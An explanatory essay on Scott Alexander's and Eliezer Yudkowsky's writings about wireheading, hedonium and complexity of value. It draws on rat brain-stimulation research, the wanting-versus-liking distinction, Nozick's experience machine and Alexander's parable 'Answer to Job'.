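# Scott Alexander on wireheading, hedonium and the value of happiness

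## Wireheading and the case against it, 2007 to 2010

Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist and essayist. He wrote first on LessWrong, the forum on reasoning and AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, then on the blog Slate Star Codex (2013 to 2020), and now writes Astral Codex Ten. In several essays, he asks whether a future of minds in permanent, unchanging bliss would be a good one. The best known of these is "Wirehead Gods on Lotus Thrones" (2014).

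Wireheading means producing reward or pleasure by acting directly on the brain, without the activities that normally bring it. The word comes from the idea of a wire in the skull, though a drug could have the same effect. Hedonium, also called utilitronium, is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of matter and energy. In philosophy, hedonism is the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and suffering the only thing bad in itself. A hedonist who wants the universe to hold as much good as possible has an obvious reason to favour wireheading and, at the extreme, hedonium, because on this view friendships, meals and discoveries are only indirect ways of producing pleasure. Most people recoil from that conclusion, and the dispute is over whether they are right to do so.

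### What the rats did

Wireheading has a real precedent in experiments on rats. In the early 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, were putting electrodes into rats' brains to see which regions influenced behaviour. *James Olds* (1999), a National Academy of Sciences biographical memoir, describes the discovery. Olds let a rat loose in an open field, gave it quarter-second bursts of current with a hand-held button, and noticed that it kept returning to the spot where it had received the last burst. He then ran tests in a Skinner box, where the rat could press a lever to switch on the current itself. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported the result.

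A rat with a well-placed electrode learned to press the lever within a minute or two, then pressed it about once or twice a second. Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, a textbook caption that cites Olds's 1956 article, reports that some rats kept pressing for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour. With the electrode in certain other places, a rat pressed the lever only two or three times in the whole experiment.

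The story that the animals starved comes from later work. In 1965 Routtenberg and Lindy gave hungry rats one hour a day in which they could press a lever for food or for brain stimulation, and some of those with electrodes in the hypothalamus chose the current so consistently that they starved. Because the rats had only that hour for both, the experiment shows how strongly the current competes with food when time is short. It doesn't establish the popular version, in which a rat with plenty of food is too blissful to eat.

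These experiments measured how hard an animal will work for something, not how much pleasure it feels. Olds's phrase "pleasure centers" was an interpretation, which Alexander questioned in 2010. Yudkowsky had no need to question it, because he argued against wireheading while granting that the wirehead has all the pleasure anyone could want.

### Why Yudkowsky refused the pill

Yudkowsky's *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007) starts from a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that real research would be less fun. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible and might be more fun, and said he would therefore make sure never to take them.

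Alexander argues against the claim that all human desires reduce to a desire for happiness, one's own or other people's. He grants that people tend to do what makes them happy, but a consequence of an act need not be the reason for it. Someone who takes an ibuprofen while writing a blog post values the end of the headache, but may care more about getting the post written. For the reduction to succeed, happiness would have to be the only consequence that matters in every decision, not just one of several or even the most important.

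He also concedes that a screensaver drawing beautiful pictures in a locked room has no value to him, and that he cannot think of any lifeless thing he would value as an end. Intuitively, he wants both a real discovery and somebody to enjoy it, and the pill supplies only the enjoyment. He then considers whether fake discoveries, or falling in love with a mindless simulation, bother him only because knowing they are fake is unpleasant. He says he would refuse the simulation even with a second pill to make him forget. That pill would remove the unpleasant knowledge, so he must be objecting to a fact about the world that the deceived person would never feel. He likewise objects to a future in which an unseen puppet master arranges everyone's contentment, because he cares whether people achieved it by their own efforts.

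*Thou Art Godshatter*, which Yudkowsky had published nine days earlier, offers an evolutionary explanation for why people value so many different things. Natural selection favours genes by one criterion, the number of copies they leave. Ancestral animals could not pursue that goal directly, because no brain represented the idea of natural selection until less than two centuries ago, and they could not work out that eating fatty food in autumn meant surviving the winter and mating in spring. Genes instead built brains with reward signals for things close at hand that tended to go along with reproduction: sweetness, sex, allies, winning an argument, finding things out. When humans evolved the ability to plan, they planned how to get those rewards. Evolution never replaced this collection, which Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire", with its single underlying goal, so people use contraception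 without any sense of missing the point.

This explains why the list of values is long, but it does not show that each item belongs there. A hedonist could even argue that if sugar, sex and curiosity all work through reward signals, maybe people are after the reward itself. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015), a review of the neuroscience, gives this some support. It reports brain imaging evidence that food, sex, drugs, music and loved ones activate heavily overlapping circuits, which it describes as a common currency. But this is evidence about how brains register good things, and it does not settle whether a person who wants to cure a disease wants the cure or the pleasure it would bring them.

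Complexity of value is the thesis that humans value many different things for their own sake and that no short formula captures them all. In January 2009 Yudkowsky used it to warn about the future, with boredom as his main example.

*In Praise of Boredom* begins by asking which repetitions count as boring. People don't want to get bored with breathing, or with the general practice of changing their minds on evidence, but they also don't want to play one level of Super Mario Brothers until the end of time, even if the pixels are tinted differently each round. Yudkowsky proposes that very low-level and very high-level processes are exempt from the need for novelty, and that people want novelty at the levels in between, meaning roughly that there is still something to learn.

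Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent being need not share this taste, even though any agent has to explore to find out what works. He imagines a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It puts a lot of resources into research at first, then shifts them to production as research yields less and less, and from then on repeats the best method it knows. It explores only as far as that helps it make more paperclips, and it never gets bored. Wanting a steady supply of new things for its own sake is therefore peculiar to humans and whatever else happened to evolve it. Aliens without that desire might replay the most exciting level of the most exciting game forever, or turn themselves into "orgasmium", his word for hedonium.

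Some simple arithmetic, which does not appear in the posts, illustrates why dropping novelty has such a drastic effect. Suppose a mind scores its future by adding up u, the goodness of each moment, and u depends only on what happens within that moment. If x* is the best available moment, the highest possible total over T moments is T × u(x*), which the mind reaches by having x* every time. The millionth x* counts as much as the first. If a second mind subtracts something for each moment that resembles the ones before it, the same plan scores badly. The second mind agrees with the first that x* is the best single experience, but it would not fill a universe with x*.

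*Value is Fragile*, eleven days later, applies this to the whole future. Yudkowsky imagines a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, which spends eternity "replaying a single highly optimized experience". Another mind has all the feelings humans enjoy, but they need not be about anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend who doesn't exist. In a third case, the discoveries are real but nobody is conscious to enjoy them, though he is unsure whether this is possible. Each future lacks only one ingredient, but he thinks each is worth almost nothing. The future without boredom loses everything else that could have filled the time, including things to learn and lives that differ from one another.

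The weak point is the claim that "almost nothing" of value would remain. In 2007 Yudkowsky had written that a joy needs a real object to have *full* value, which suggests that joy alone has some. If so, a universe of repeated joy would have that partial value in each of an enormous number of moments. A single omission would ruin everything only if values combine more like a product than a sum, so that a zero in one wipes out the rest. Yudkowsky asserts this for some dimensions of value, grants that it fails for others, and relies on the bulk of his earlier posts to defend it.

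Readers also challenged the example. A commenter named Robin asked whether this was the human idea of boredom or just Yudkowsky's, since many people happily win in the same way year after year and want the new car for its status. Another saw no reason not to turn into orgasmium once suffering elsewhere had been dealt with. The replaying mind also never has the unpleasant feeling of boredom, so the objection has to come from people outside it who value novelty for its own sake. Yudkowsky accepts this. He holds that people can judge only by human values, and that the wish for a varied and surprising universe is one of the values someone would have to carry forward.

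### The hedonist's reply

Under the 2007 post, a reader signing as Toby pointed out that two theories share the name "hedonism". Psychological hedonism is the claim that people ultimately aim at their own happiness, and hedonism proper is the claim that happiness is the only thing that makes a person's life go well. Toby rejected the psychological claim and thought Yudkowsky had good reason to reject it too. But he argued that a person could, without contradiction, fight to avoid the pill and still have a better life if somebody slipped it into their drink. The question was what someone should do, which is separate from the psychological fact of what they would do.

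Toby argued for the ethical version. He claimed that, on close inspection, there is almost nothing we would still want if it brought no happiness, and that people who say otherwise are failing to imagine the case properly. He also argued that something that never affects a person's mind cannot make that person's life go better. The main rival theory, which counts the satisfaction of preferences, has awkward results. For example, if a husband and wife each want the other's life to go well, they might count twice as much as single people. Toby thought that excluding the preferences that should not count leads back to hedonism. Another reader then asked about a universe of computers that only run, over and over, a program simulating one person in a state of ultimate happiness. Toby's theory appears to recommend such a universe, which is an example of hedonium.

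A later blog post, *For the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2014), makes the same reply with a more everyday example. Its author can spend hours clicking around on Facebook or drifting through a grocery store, gets more misery than pleasure from it, and has no desire to treat whatever drives this behaviour as an ultimate value. The post adds that if our values had to explain our behaviour, we would end up with genetic fitness as our ultimate value, which nobody in this debate wants.

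It seems right that refusing the pill proves a motive but does not by itself prove a value. The Facebook case is not quite parallel, though, because on reflection the clicker disowns the clicking, while Yudkowsky stands by his refusal. The hedonists also rely on the kind of evidence they dismiss. Toby's test is to consider what we would want if happiness were taken out, which assumes that considered wants are a guide to what is good. The 2014 post rests on its author's inability to imagine anything valuable that is neither pleasant nor painful, but Yudkowsky reports imagining such a thing. Both sides rely on somebody's judgement about cases to find out what is good.

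### "Are Wireheads Happy?"

In "Are Wireheads Happy?", which he posted on LessWrong in 2010 under the name Yvain, Alexander set aside whether happiness without struggle is real happiness and asked whether wireheads enjoy themselves. Neuroscientists had begun to separate wanting, the motivation to get a thing, from liking, the pleasure of having it. Someone who spends a joyless hour clicking has the first without the second. Wireheads seem to enjoy themselves because they get upset when someone takes the device away and will do anything to get it back, but this behavior is evidence of wanting, not liking.

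Alexander sees a gap between wanting and enjoying in his own habits. He would rank Pringles behind dozens of other foods and usually feels no urge to eat them. After one chip, his motivation to eat a second "goes through the roof", though his opinion of the taste doesn't change. By contrast, he loved every second of writing a novel but never got past the second chapter, because he could not make himself sit down and start. He has the same trouble with long walks, yoga and reading fiction. He can be nearly certain that one activity will make him happier than another and still do the other.

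Alexander then cites a University of Michigan study of rats. By his account, it found separate circuits for wanting and liking, and the researchers could disable either without affecting the other. They measured liking by how many times a rat licked its lips. Rats without the liking circuit ate just as much but never licked their lips. Rats without the wanting circuit enjoyed food when they got it but made little effort to seek it out. He reports that dopamine drives wanting and opioids drive liking. So a person who found a black-market brain surgeon to wirehead them could end up with no happiness, only an overwhelming wish to keep the current on.

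### How well the neuroscience holds up

The University of Michigan's *Why “wanting” and “liking” something simultaneously is overwhelming* (2007) describes the experiment a little differently. Kyle Smith and Kent Berridge injected an opioid drug into a small "hotspot" at the front base of the rat's brain. The rats ate three times as much as normal and licked their lips twice as often as usual when they tasted sugar. In some rats the experimenters also injected an opioid blocker into a different hotspot. These rats still ate three times as much as normal, but the *extra* liking vanished. The blocker cancelled only the increase in liking, not liking altogether, but the result still separates liking from wanting. The team stained the brain tissue afterwards to see which circuits had been active, whereas Alexander says they used MRI.

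The other half of his summary fits older experiments better. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant regions. They never ate, drank or pursued any reward on their own, but they licked their lips normally when an experimenter put sugar solution into their mouths. Researchers have since found a similar pattern in people. Suppressing dopamine reduces how much people say they want a reward but not how much they like it, and Parkinson's patients, whose dopamine is depleted, rate chocolate and vanilla milkshakes normally.

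The same review describes an experiment with cocaine users that is the closest thing to Alexander's unhappy wirehead. One button delivered a very low dose of cocaine and another delivered saline. The users said that both buttons were worthless and gave saline, but they kept pressing the cocaine button more.

His pairing of chemicals with functions is too neat, because opioids also drive wanting. According to *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, opioid injections anywhere in one part of the rat's nucleus accumbens raised food intake two- to eightfold, but they raised liking at only one site of about a cubic millimetre. Dopamine fits his pairing better. Berridge and Kringelbach report that stimulating it even inside that site makes rats eat more without making them like sugar more. They put "liking" in quotation marks when they mean lip-licking,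 since such reactions can occur in people without conscious pleasure. Lip-licking is therefore good evidence of how a rat's brain responds to sugar, but weaker evidence of what, if anything, the rat feels.

Berridge contributed to most of this research, and not all researchers agree with it. Robinson and Berridge quote prominent addiction researchers who still write as if a fall in dopamine dulled pleasure. But the basic distinction between wanting and liking has spread well beyond one laboratory. *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating*, a 2026 review, uses it to explain why people overeat food they do not especially enjoy. Berridge and Kringelbach conclude that the classic pleasure electrodes "may not generate pleasure after all", and they are right to say only "may". Alexander's wirehead, who craves the current and gets nothing from it, is a real possibility, and probably a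 better guess about Olds's rats than bliss.

That finding concerns where the electrodes were placed. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, a 2018 review, describes the brain's circuitry for liking as small and fragile compared with its robust circuitry for wanting, which makes a truly blissful wirehead harder to build, but not impossible. Jeff Kaufman made this point in a footnote to *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* (2012), where he wrote that people can presumably work out which they are stimulating and choose pleasure, or both pleasure and wanting. Alexander's essay contains no argument against that kind of wirehead, so one has to go back to Yudkowsky's.

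### Which one to serve

Alexander thought the distinction between wanting and liking mattered well beyond electrodes, because large parts of economics and philosophy treat the two as one thing. Economists use the term "revealed preferences" for the idea that people's choices show what they value, whatever they say. He quotes from memory a quip by the economist Steven Landsburg that two out of three New Yorkers say they would rather live elsewhere, and since all of them could leave, two out of three New Yorkers lie to pollsters. A commenter found that the figure was 39 per cent and that these people had said they would leave "if they could", so staying did not make their answer a lie. Alexander suggests instead that a man who works late to afford an iPhone may enjoy his family more but be more strongly motivated to work. In that case, he is sincere about what he values, but his choices have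 partly been hijacked.

The sharpest objection was that Alexander used "utility" in two senses. He had written that if you choose X over Y, then by definition X has higher utility for you, so utility tracks wanting, and that good utilitarians try to maximize utility. A commenter called Benthamite replied that in decision theory "utility" is a number that represents a consistent set of preferences, while ethicists discussing utilitarianism use it to mean pleasure, or the good. The rat studies are therefore a problem for neither theory, only for the confused view that a hedonistic utilitarian ought to maximize the numbers that describe people's choices. Another reader thought this objection unfair and saw a way to read the essay with one meaning throughout, but Alexander accepted the criticism. He said that in his own mind he "was definitely equivocating", and added that if preferences cannot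 tell us what is ethically good, utilitarianism becomes a lot harder.

The concession makes the argument neater but leaves a practical problem, because anyone who wants to help others still has to decide what to aim for. Giving people what they want can clearly go wrong, as in Kaufman's example of a small child by a fire who insists on having a glowing coal. In his other example, a government that gives people what they like forcibly wires up the last holdouts at the age of thirty, because the harm of forcing them is so much smaller than the decades of joy that follow. One of Alexander's readers knew that research on happiness favours long walks, charity and peaceful hobbies over stressful careers and children, but she would still rather have what she wanted than what would make her happy. Alexander wrote that going too far towards liking produces something that differs from wireheading only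 in where the probe sits, while going too far towards wanting leaves people collecting shiny things they do not enjoy. He ended the essay by asking whether altruists, governments or a well-meaning AI should respect wanting or liking, and did not answer the question.

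## "Wirehead Gods on Lotus Thrones", 2014

In "Wirehead Gods on Lotus Thrones", posted on Slate Star Codex on 28 January 2014, Alexander supposed that wireheads enjoy themselves, which he had doubted in 2010, and asked why the idea of wireheading still disgusts people. The essay is reprinted in Slate Star Codex Abridged's collection *Powers, complete mental revision, ultraintelligence, posthumanity…*. It is short, and most of it leads up to an observation in the last few paragraphs.

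### Omnipotence and boredom

Alexander imagines posthuman descendants whose technology can do anything, which makes every activity too easy to be interesting. Trade is pointless because a nanofactory, a machine that assembles goods from atoms, can supply a mansion the size of a planet. Beings might still compete for computing power, but they would all play perfectly, so whoever started ahead would stay ahead. Athletes could improve by entering a higher number for athletic ability. In Alexander's scenario, the World Anti-Doping Agency responds by making everyone compete in an original human body, but spectators can simulate the match molecule by molecule and know the result long before it starts. Paintings aren't mysterious because viewers can work out the painter's exact state of mind from them. They can't enlighten viewers either, since viewers' minds are already in the best possible order.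 Science is either finished or done by running the best known algorithm, and the same is true of the search for better algorithms.

The list leaves out friendship and love, which people don't value mainly for being difficult or uncertain. The passage on art also assumes that perfect minds would differ only in computing power, but two perfect reasoners could still care about different things and be interested in each other for that reason. Omnipotence would spoil many pastimes, but Alexander hasn't shown that it would spoil everything. According to Alexander's Astral Codex Ten review, the philosopher Nick Bostrom later wrote a book on the same question, in which safe wireheading limits how bad things could get.

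Alexander sees two ways of coping. Some beings might artificially limit their intelligence to regain uncertainty and choice. They might take on human brains and bodies and live among others who had done the same. They might even make themselves forget that they were posthuman, so that they wouldn't be tempted to use their powers at the first hardship. He thinks there is a "moderate probability" that this has already happened.

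Others might reject such games and edit themselves instead. They would remove their capacity for boredom and their desire for art and science, then make themselves deliriously happy whatever happened. Yudkowsky's warning about minds without boredom does not quite apply to them, because the mind he describes replays the same experience and misses everything it could have learned, while Alexander's posthumans have already learned it all. If wanting novelty roughly means wanting something left to learn, they could never satisfy that desire, and keeping it would only make them miserable.

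### The woman with the dial

Alexander explains "wireheading" with Olds's rats, repeating the popular but exaggerated story that they pressed the lever until they died. He then says that the same thing happened in people with chronic pain, and quotes a description of one patient from a case report by Portenoy and colleagues (1986), *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, in the journal *Pain*. The patient was a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and a dial that let her adjust the current.

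Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) gives a longer extract than Alexander does. Soon after the implant, the woman noticed that the electrode also produced erotic sensations. She heightened them by running the current continuously at 75 per cent of the maximum, often adding short bursts at full strength, though these bursts never brought her to orgasm. She kept going despite several episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. At worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. She developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial, and she tampered with the device to get more current. At times she begged for limits on her access to it, then demanded it back after a short break. In the last two years before the report, she had frequent attacks of anxiety, felt detached from herself, had periods when she drank fluids compulsively, and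 did almost nothing.

Alexander says it is unclear whether such patients are too happy to stop or have simply acquired a compulsion, and he guesses that both are involved. The full extract supports him on the pleasure, though he doesn't quote that part. But the patient's anxiety is hard to square with bliss. A blissful person might still ask for limits out of concern for her family, but that would not explain the panic or the sense of detachment. Much of her behaviour looks like wanting without much liking, a distinction Alexander had written about in 2010. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. They also found that the current increased glucose use on both sides of the brain, which shows that its effects were widespread but not that they were pleasant.

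Other patients seem to have coped better. Mind Hacks mentions a man with Parkinson's disease who found that switching his implant on and off gave him a morphine-like sensation, and became quite fond of it. A reader of Kaj Sotala's LessWrong post *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead* (2010) remembered an experiment in which people carried a stimulator for about a week while going on with their normal lives, and all but one pressed the button no more than ten times a day. When asked for a reference, the reader could find only a retold anecdote involving the psychiatrist Robert Heath, so this is weak evidence.

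Alexander then says that drug use is messy while "wireheading is perfect". That is a fair assumption about posthumans, but it means the patient is no longer an example of what he is discussing. His readers have just pictured her ulcerated finger, though, and probably associate some of her misery with the next scene.

### The room and the throne

In the usual picture of wireheading, posthumans sit in dingy rooms taking endless hits of a super-drug, and use only as much of their knowledge and power as it takes to keep the drug and nutrients flowing. Alexander thinks this is probably better than a desperate search for something to do, but he finds it hard not to feel contempt.

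He then imagines the posthumans instead as Buddhas on vast lotus thrones. They are aware of everything that happens in the universe and why, and they accept all of it calmly, from the fall of a sparrow to the destruction of a galaxy. Suffering and death are gone, so their only obligation is to reflect on their own perfection, omnipotence and omniscience, which gives them boundless joy. "I am pretty okay with this future," he writes. His reaction surprises him, because he seems only to have replaced the room with a throne and called the feeling "cosmic bliss" instead of "drug-addled pleasure".

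The argument has four premises:

1. The future of wireheads in dingy rooms seems terrible.
2. The future of the lotus gods seems good.
3. The two futures differ only in decoration.
4. Decoration cannot turn a terrible future into a good one.

If the third and fourth premises are true, the two reactions cannot both be right, but the argument doesn't establish which to drop. A hedonist will approve of the wireheads as well as the gods, but someone else could just as consistently hold both in contempt. Or both reactions might be exaggerated, and the shared future might be mildly good or mildly bad.

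Some people find enlightenment less appealing because it resembles wireheading. In Jacob's interview *Peanut Butter* (2018), a man who goes by deluks917 says that authentic Buddhism is "basically a guide to wireheading", because a strict monk sits and meditates all day, eats one bowl of rice and has found a way to be very happy. Deluks917 believes this works, and meditates for half an hour a day. But he would turn down a device that made him a wirehead, and for the same reason he is not very interested in reaching nirvana.

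Alexander does not choose, so the essay does not endorse wireheading. He says the difference *seems* more like decoration than substance, and ends by asking whether he should worry about it. He reports approving of the gods, then immediately gives a reason to distrust that approval.

### Is the difference only decoration?

The third premise is the weak one. Someone who accepts complexity of value can find several differences between the scenes besides the furniture. The gods are calm and contemplate what they know, whereas the wireheads need one hit after another and leave their knowledge unused. The gods also have no duties left. Alexander does not say whether anyone outside the dingy rooms still needs help, and readers may well suppose that somebody does. This matters to deluks917, who says he might accept wireheading if everything were fine in the world, though he might still refuse.

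The gods' joy is also about something real, their own perfection and omniscience. Yudkowsky found this missing from the pill. A hedonist can reply that what the joy is about makes no difference to how the gods feel. They meet a sparrow's fall and a galaxy's end with the same equanimity, and if they are the self-editing posthumans from earlier in the essay, they would be just as happy whatever they knew. This reply has some force, but the knowledge could still be worth having even if their happiness does not depend on it.

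To find out what drives the change in reaction, one has to vary one feature at a time. Take two features, the setting (room or throne) and knowledge (ignorant or all-knowing), and keep the pleasure the same throughout. Suppose a reader scores the ignorant wirehead in the room at −4 and the all-knowing god on the throne at +4. At least four patterns fit those two scores:

| What changes the score | Room, ignorant | Throne, ignorant | Room, all-knowing | Throne, all-knowing |
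|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting only | −4 | +4 | −4 | +4 |
| Knowledge only | −4 | −4 | +4 | +4 |
| Both equally | −4 | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| Only the two together | −4 | −4 | −4 | +4 |

The first and last columns are the same in every row and are roughly the two cases Alexander compares, although his wireheads have knowledge and ignore it. A reader whose scores match the first row is responding to decoration and should worry, as Alexander suggests. In the second row the throne has no effect, and both reactions can be right because the reader values knowledge and one scene has more of it. In the third row decoration accounts for half of the change. The last row is harder to interpret. The reader may think knowledge is worth having only in splendid surroundings, which would be odd, but more likely they can't believe in an omniscient being who lives in a dingy room.

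In one of the two middle columns, an all-knowing, serene being sits in a bare room. It resembles a hermit in a cave, and many people admire hermits. The being in the other column, who sits on a lotus throne, feels wonderful and understands nothing, resembles a drugged king. If those reactions are typical, people's judgments depend largely on knowledge, and the third premise fails. The Dalai Lama seems to have drawn the line in the same place. *Wirehead Hedonism* quotes him telling a neuroscience congress in 2005 that he would be the first patient for an electrode that safely removed negative emotions, provided that it did not impair "intelligence and the critical mind". An electrode is about as undignified as the dingy room, and he did not object to it. But he was talking about removing bad feelings, a more modest aim than permanent bliss.

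Some objections to ordinary wireheading apply equally to the gods on lotus thrones. A commenter on *Why No Wireheading?* (2011) argued that wireheading is death, because a person walks into a room, never walks out, and never changes anything in the world again. The gods never leave their thrones either, and they never use their omnipotence. So someone can prefer the gods' existence to ordinary wireheading and still want neither.

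### Nozick's experience machine

Philosophers usually discuss such cases through the experience machine, a thought experiment that Robert Nozick published in 1974. The machine gives its users whatever experiences they would most enjoy, and while plugged in they believe it is all real. If hedonism is true, people should plug in, but most say they wouldn't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84 per cent of participants preferred reality in one survey, and 71 per cent did in another that used a shorter version of the story.

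The usual explanation for refusing Nozick's experience machine is that people want contact with reality as well as pleasant feelings. That objection does not apply to the lotus gods, who have no false beliefs and know more about reality than anyone ever has. It does not quite fit the wireheads either, because someone can ignore the world without being wrong about it. The beings in Alexander's essay who most resemble the machine's user are the posthumans who take human form and forget what they are. They too choose to hold a large false belief, although the people they meet are real, and Alexander expresses no contempt for them.

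Several philosophers have questioned whether the refusals show much. Dan Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argues that the best explanation for them is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Philosophy Break's *Does Nozick's Experience Machine Refute Hedonism?* describes a reversed version by Lorenzo Buscicchi, in which a credible source tells you that you are already in an experience machine, and you have no idea what reality would be like. Anyone who would stay in that machine but would not enter a new one does not simply prefer reality. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions About the Experience Machine*, lists six philosophers who think bias or irrelevant factors distort these intuitions.

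Alexander's comparison uses a similar method, since he also looks for a reaction that changes with something that should not matter. But status quo bias cannot easily explain his result, because both of his futures are about equally far from present life and a preference for the familiar should count against both. Distrust of technology, which Philosophy Break also discusses, explains it better, since the room has a drug supply and nutrient pumps while the throne has no visible machinery.

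In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick also makes a point that does count against the gods. He asks readers to graph happiness over a lifetime, and says most people would prefer a rising line to a falling one with the same total, and would even give up some happiness to have their lives improve. The gods' line is flat, and if they are already as happy as possible, it cannot rise. If the maximum is h and a life lasts for a time T, permanent maximum happiness adds up to hT. A steady climb from zero to h adds up to half of that, which is a lot to give up for a better shape, but a climb from nine-tenths of h to h loses only 5 per cent. People who care even a little about direction might choose to start slightly below perfect bliss.

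### Could someone be wrong about not wanting it?

LessWrong's readers had already argued in January 2010 about whether a person who does not want to wirehead might be mistaken. Wei Dai, a frequent contributor, had suggested that a benevolent AI might tell us we would prefer wireheading if we knew what it felt like. Sotala replied that people can be wrong about what they will like, but not about what they want.

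Sotala's argument relied on wanting being separate from liking. Engineers could build a wirehead who craves more, one who is indifferent to whether the pleasure continues, or one who enjoys every minute and wants it to stop. What the wirehead says afterwards therefore depends on how they built the device, and isn't evidence of what the person wanted before. Sotala illustrated this with "anti-wireheading", in which someone is in excruciating pain but their brain compels them to seek more of it. Nobody would say the victim had been wrong not to want this. Kaufman later faced the same problem and specified that he meant *current* preferences, because a person wireheaded by force might afterwards object even more strongly to being disconnected.

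Wei Dai answered that this was a different argument from his. He accepted changes in what people want if they came from new evidence or from correcting an error in reasoning, but not if they came from brain damage. Learning what wireheading feels like would count as evidence. Someone might choose red ice cream over blue only because they like the colour red, he said, but surely they would switch if a trustworthy AI predicted that they would choose blue once they knew how both tasted. Sotala agreed, but said that the AI would only be helping them to get what they already wanted, which was good ice cream. Someone who wanted the best ice cream *that isn't blue* would not switch, and likewise someone who wanted the best life whose enjoyment does not come from wireheading would not choose wireheading.

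One reader called that last preference neurotic. The reader argued that people would welcome most small improvements to their minds, then the next ones, until they were just short of total wireheading and could see that it was the way to be. This is not a strong reply, because each improvement also changes the person who judges the next one. The process itself may produce the final approval, as it does with the anti-wirehead.

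Another reader objected that a person who refuses sushi, gives in to a friend and then eats it all the time was surely wrong about sushi. A further commenter explained that the cases differ because the person who refuses sushi wrongly expects it to taste bad, while the person who refuses to wirehead correctly expects enormous pleasure. rwallace added that nobody may rewire a person without prior informed consent, even if that person is mistaken. Wei Dai had claimed only that people who don't know what wireheading feels like should be less sure that they don't want it, and had not proposed forcing anyone.

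Alexander's contempt for wireheading changes with how it is described, which shows another way to be wrong about it. Somebody can predict the pleasure perfectly and still misjudge wireheading because they are really objecting to the dingy room. They can find this out from a second description of the same facts, without an electrode or a guess about their future self, so the anti-wirehead is not a counterexample. In Wei Dai's terms, changing their mind would be correcting an error, which he counted as acceptable. Sotala could reply that some people just want a good life that isn't lived in a dingy room, but few would defend that as a reason to refuse boundless joy. All of this assumes that the facts are the same in both descriptions. They are not the same for someone who values the gods' knowledge, so that person has not made a mistake yet.

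### Gods and hedonium

Alexander names neither hedonium nor complexity of value in the essay, and his approval of the gods does not extend to hedonium. The gods are persons, each with a point of view, an understanding of the universe and a self to reflect on, while hedonium need not contain anyone who knows or remembers anything. Alexander returns to the lotus thrones in "Answer to Job" (2015), where he raises the question of whether beings in perfect bliss even count as separate people.

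Someone who wants hedonium would also find the gods very wasteful. A mind aware of everything in the universe needs an enormous amount of memory, and most of that memory produces no pleasure. If one part in a thousand of a god produced its joy, the same matter rearranged as hedonium could produce about a thousand times as much. Readers who approve of the gods purely for their pleasure should therefore want to dismantle them. If that horrifies them, they must value something else about the gods, which is a reason to doubt that the throne was only decoration.

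## Identical blissful minds and extreme moral conclusions, 2015 to 2018

The case for hedonium depends on the idea that a billion blissful minds are a billion times as good as one. In "Answer to Job", a short parable Alexander posted on 15 March 2015, God has a reason to reject this idea.

### Why God made a universe with boils

Job asks why a perfect God would create a universe so full of evil when he could have made a just and happy one. God answers that he did make that one, and could not make it twice. He assumes a computational theory of identity, on which a person is a pattern of information processing, so running the same pattern again does not create a new person. Two people who experience nothing but bliss are therefore the same person. Job suggests making a copy of the perfect universe with one small difference, such as a sun shaped like a cube. God has done that too, along with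 every other variation that could reasonably be called perfect. He then made universes with a little evil, and later ones with a great deal. He wants to create every possible being whose lifetime happiness exceeds its suffering.

The most perfect universe again has lotus thrones. It has no space, because space separates people from what they desire, and no time, because a maximally blissful state must not change. Bodiless beings sit on the thrones and contemplate the perfection of all things. Alexander writes "beings", but if they experience only bliss, they are a single being by God's own premise.

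Job would rather live there. God asks whether destroying every other universe would make Job happier, or would just kill him while the beings stayed on their thrones. Job then points out that he has lost his money, family and health and would prefer never to have been born, which arguably puts him below God's threshold. God says "Hmmmmmmmm" and disappears, and Job gets back twice what he had.

Alexander added a note saying that, according to commenters, a Christian philosopher, whom he does not name, had published the idea five years earlier. Philosophers call this kind of argument a multiverse theodicy (a theodicy explains why a good God allows evil). Pittard (2022), in *The Skeptical Challenge of the Theistic Multiverse*, describes its central idea as being that God can create infinitely many universes without sacrificing anything, so a universe does not have to be very good to be worth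 creating. In a footnote, Pittard lists O'Connor (2008), Megill (2011), Hudson (2013) and Turner (2015). Megill comes closest to Alexander's "five years ago", but the date is the only evidence that Megill is the philosopher the commenters meant.

### What identical copies would be worth

"Answer to Job" is fiction and does not mention hedonium, but God's premise that identical minds count as one would greatly reduce hedonium's value. Suppose that the best mind a given lump of matter can support has an experience worth 100 units of pleasure. A billion copies of that mind are worth 100 billion units if every mind counts separately, but only 100 if God's premise is right. On that premise, a single new pleasure worth 1 unit would add more value than another billion copies, so even a hedonist can have a reason to want variety.

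The premise would also reduce the value of static bliss, a state of maximal happiness that never changes. If identical experiences in different places count once, it is hard to see why identical experiences at different times should count twice, so an eternity of one perfect moment would be worth only one moment. Yudkowsky reached nearly the same conclusion about endless replay, but he did so because he values novelty for its own sake, which a hedonist does not.

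The variety can be trivial, though. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, points out that on God's premise an exact copy adds nothing, while a copy with a different shade of colour in the background adds its full value. The best future would then be a huge number of almost identical lives. Alexander uses the same trick in *But For Another Gives Its Ease*, a chapter of his novel *Unsong* that retells the parable. There, God makes a world of pure bliss with a giant letter aleph in the centre, then another with a giant bet. Somebody building hedonium could likewise give each unit a faintly perceptible serial number so that no two were identical.

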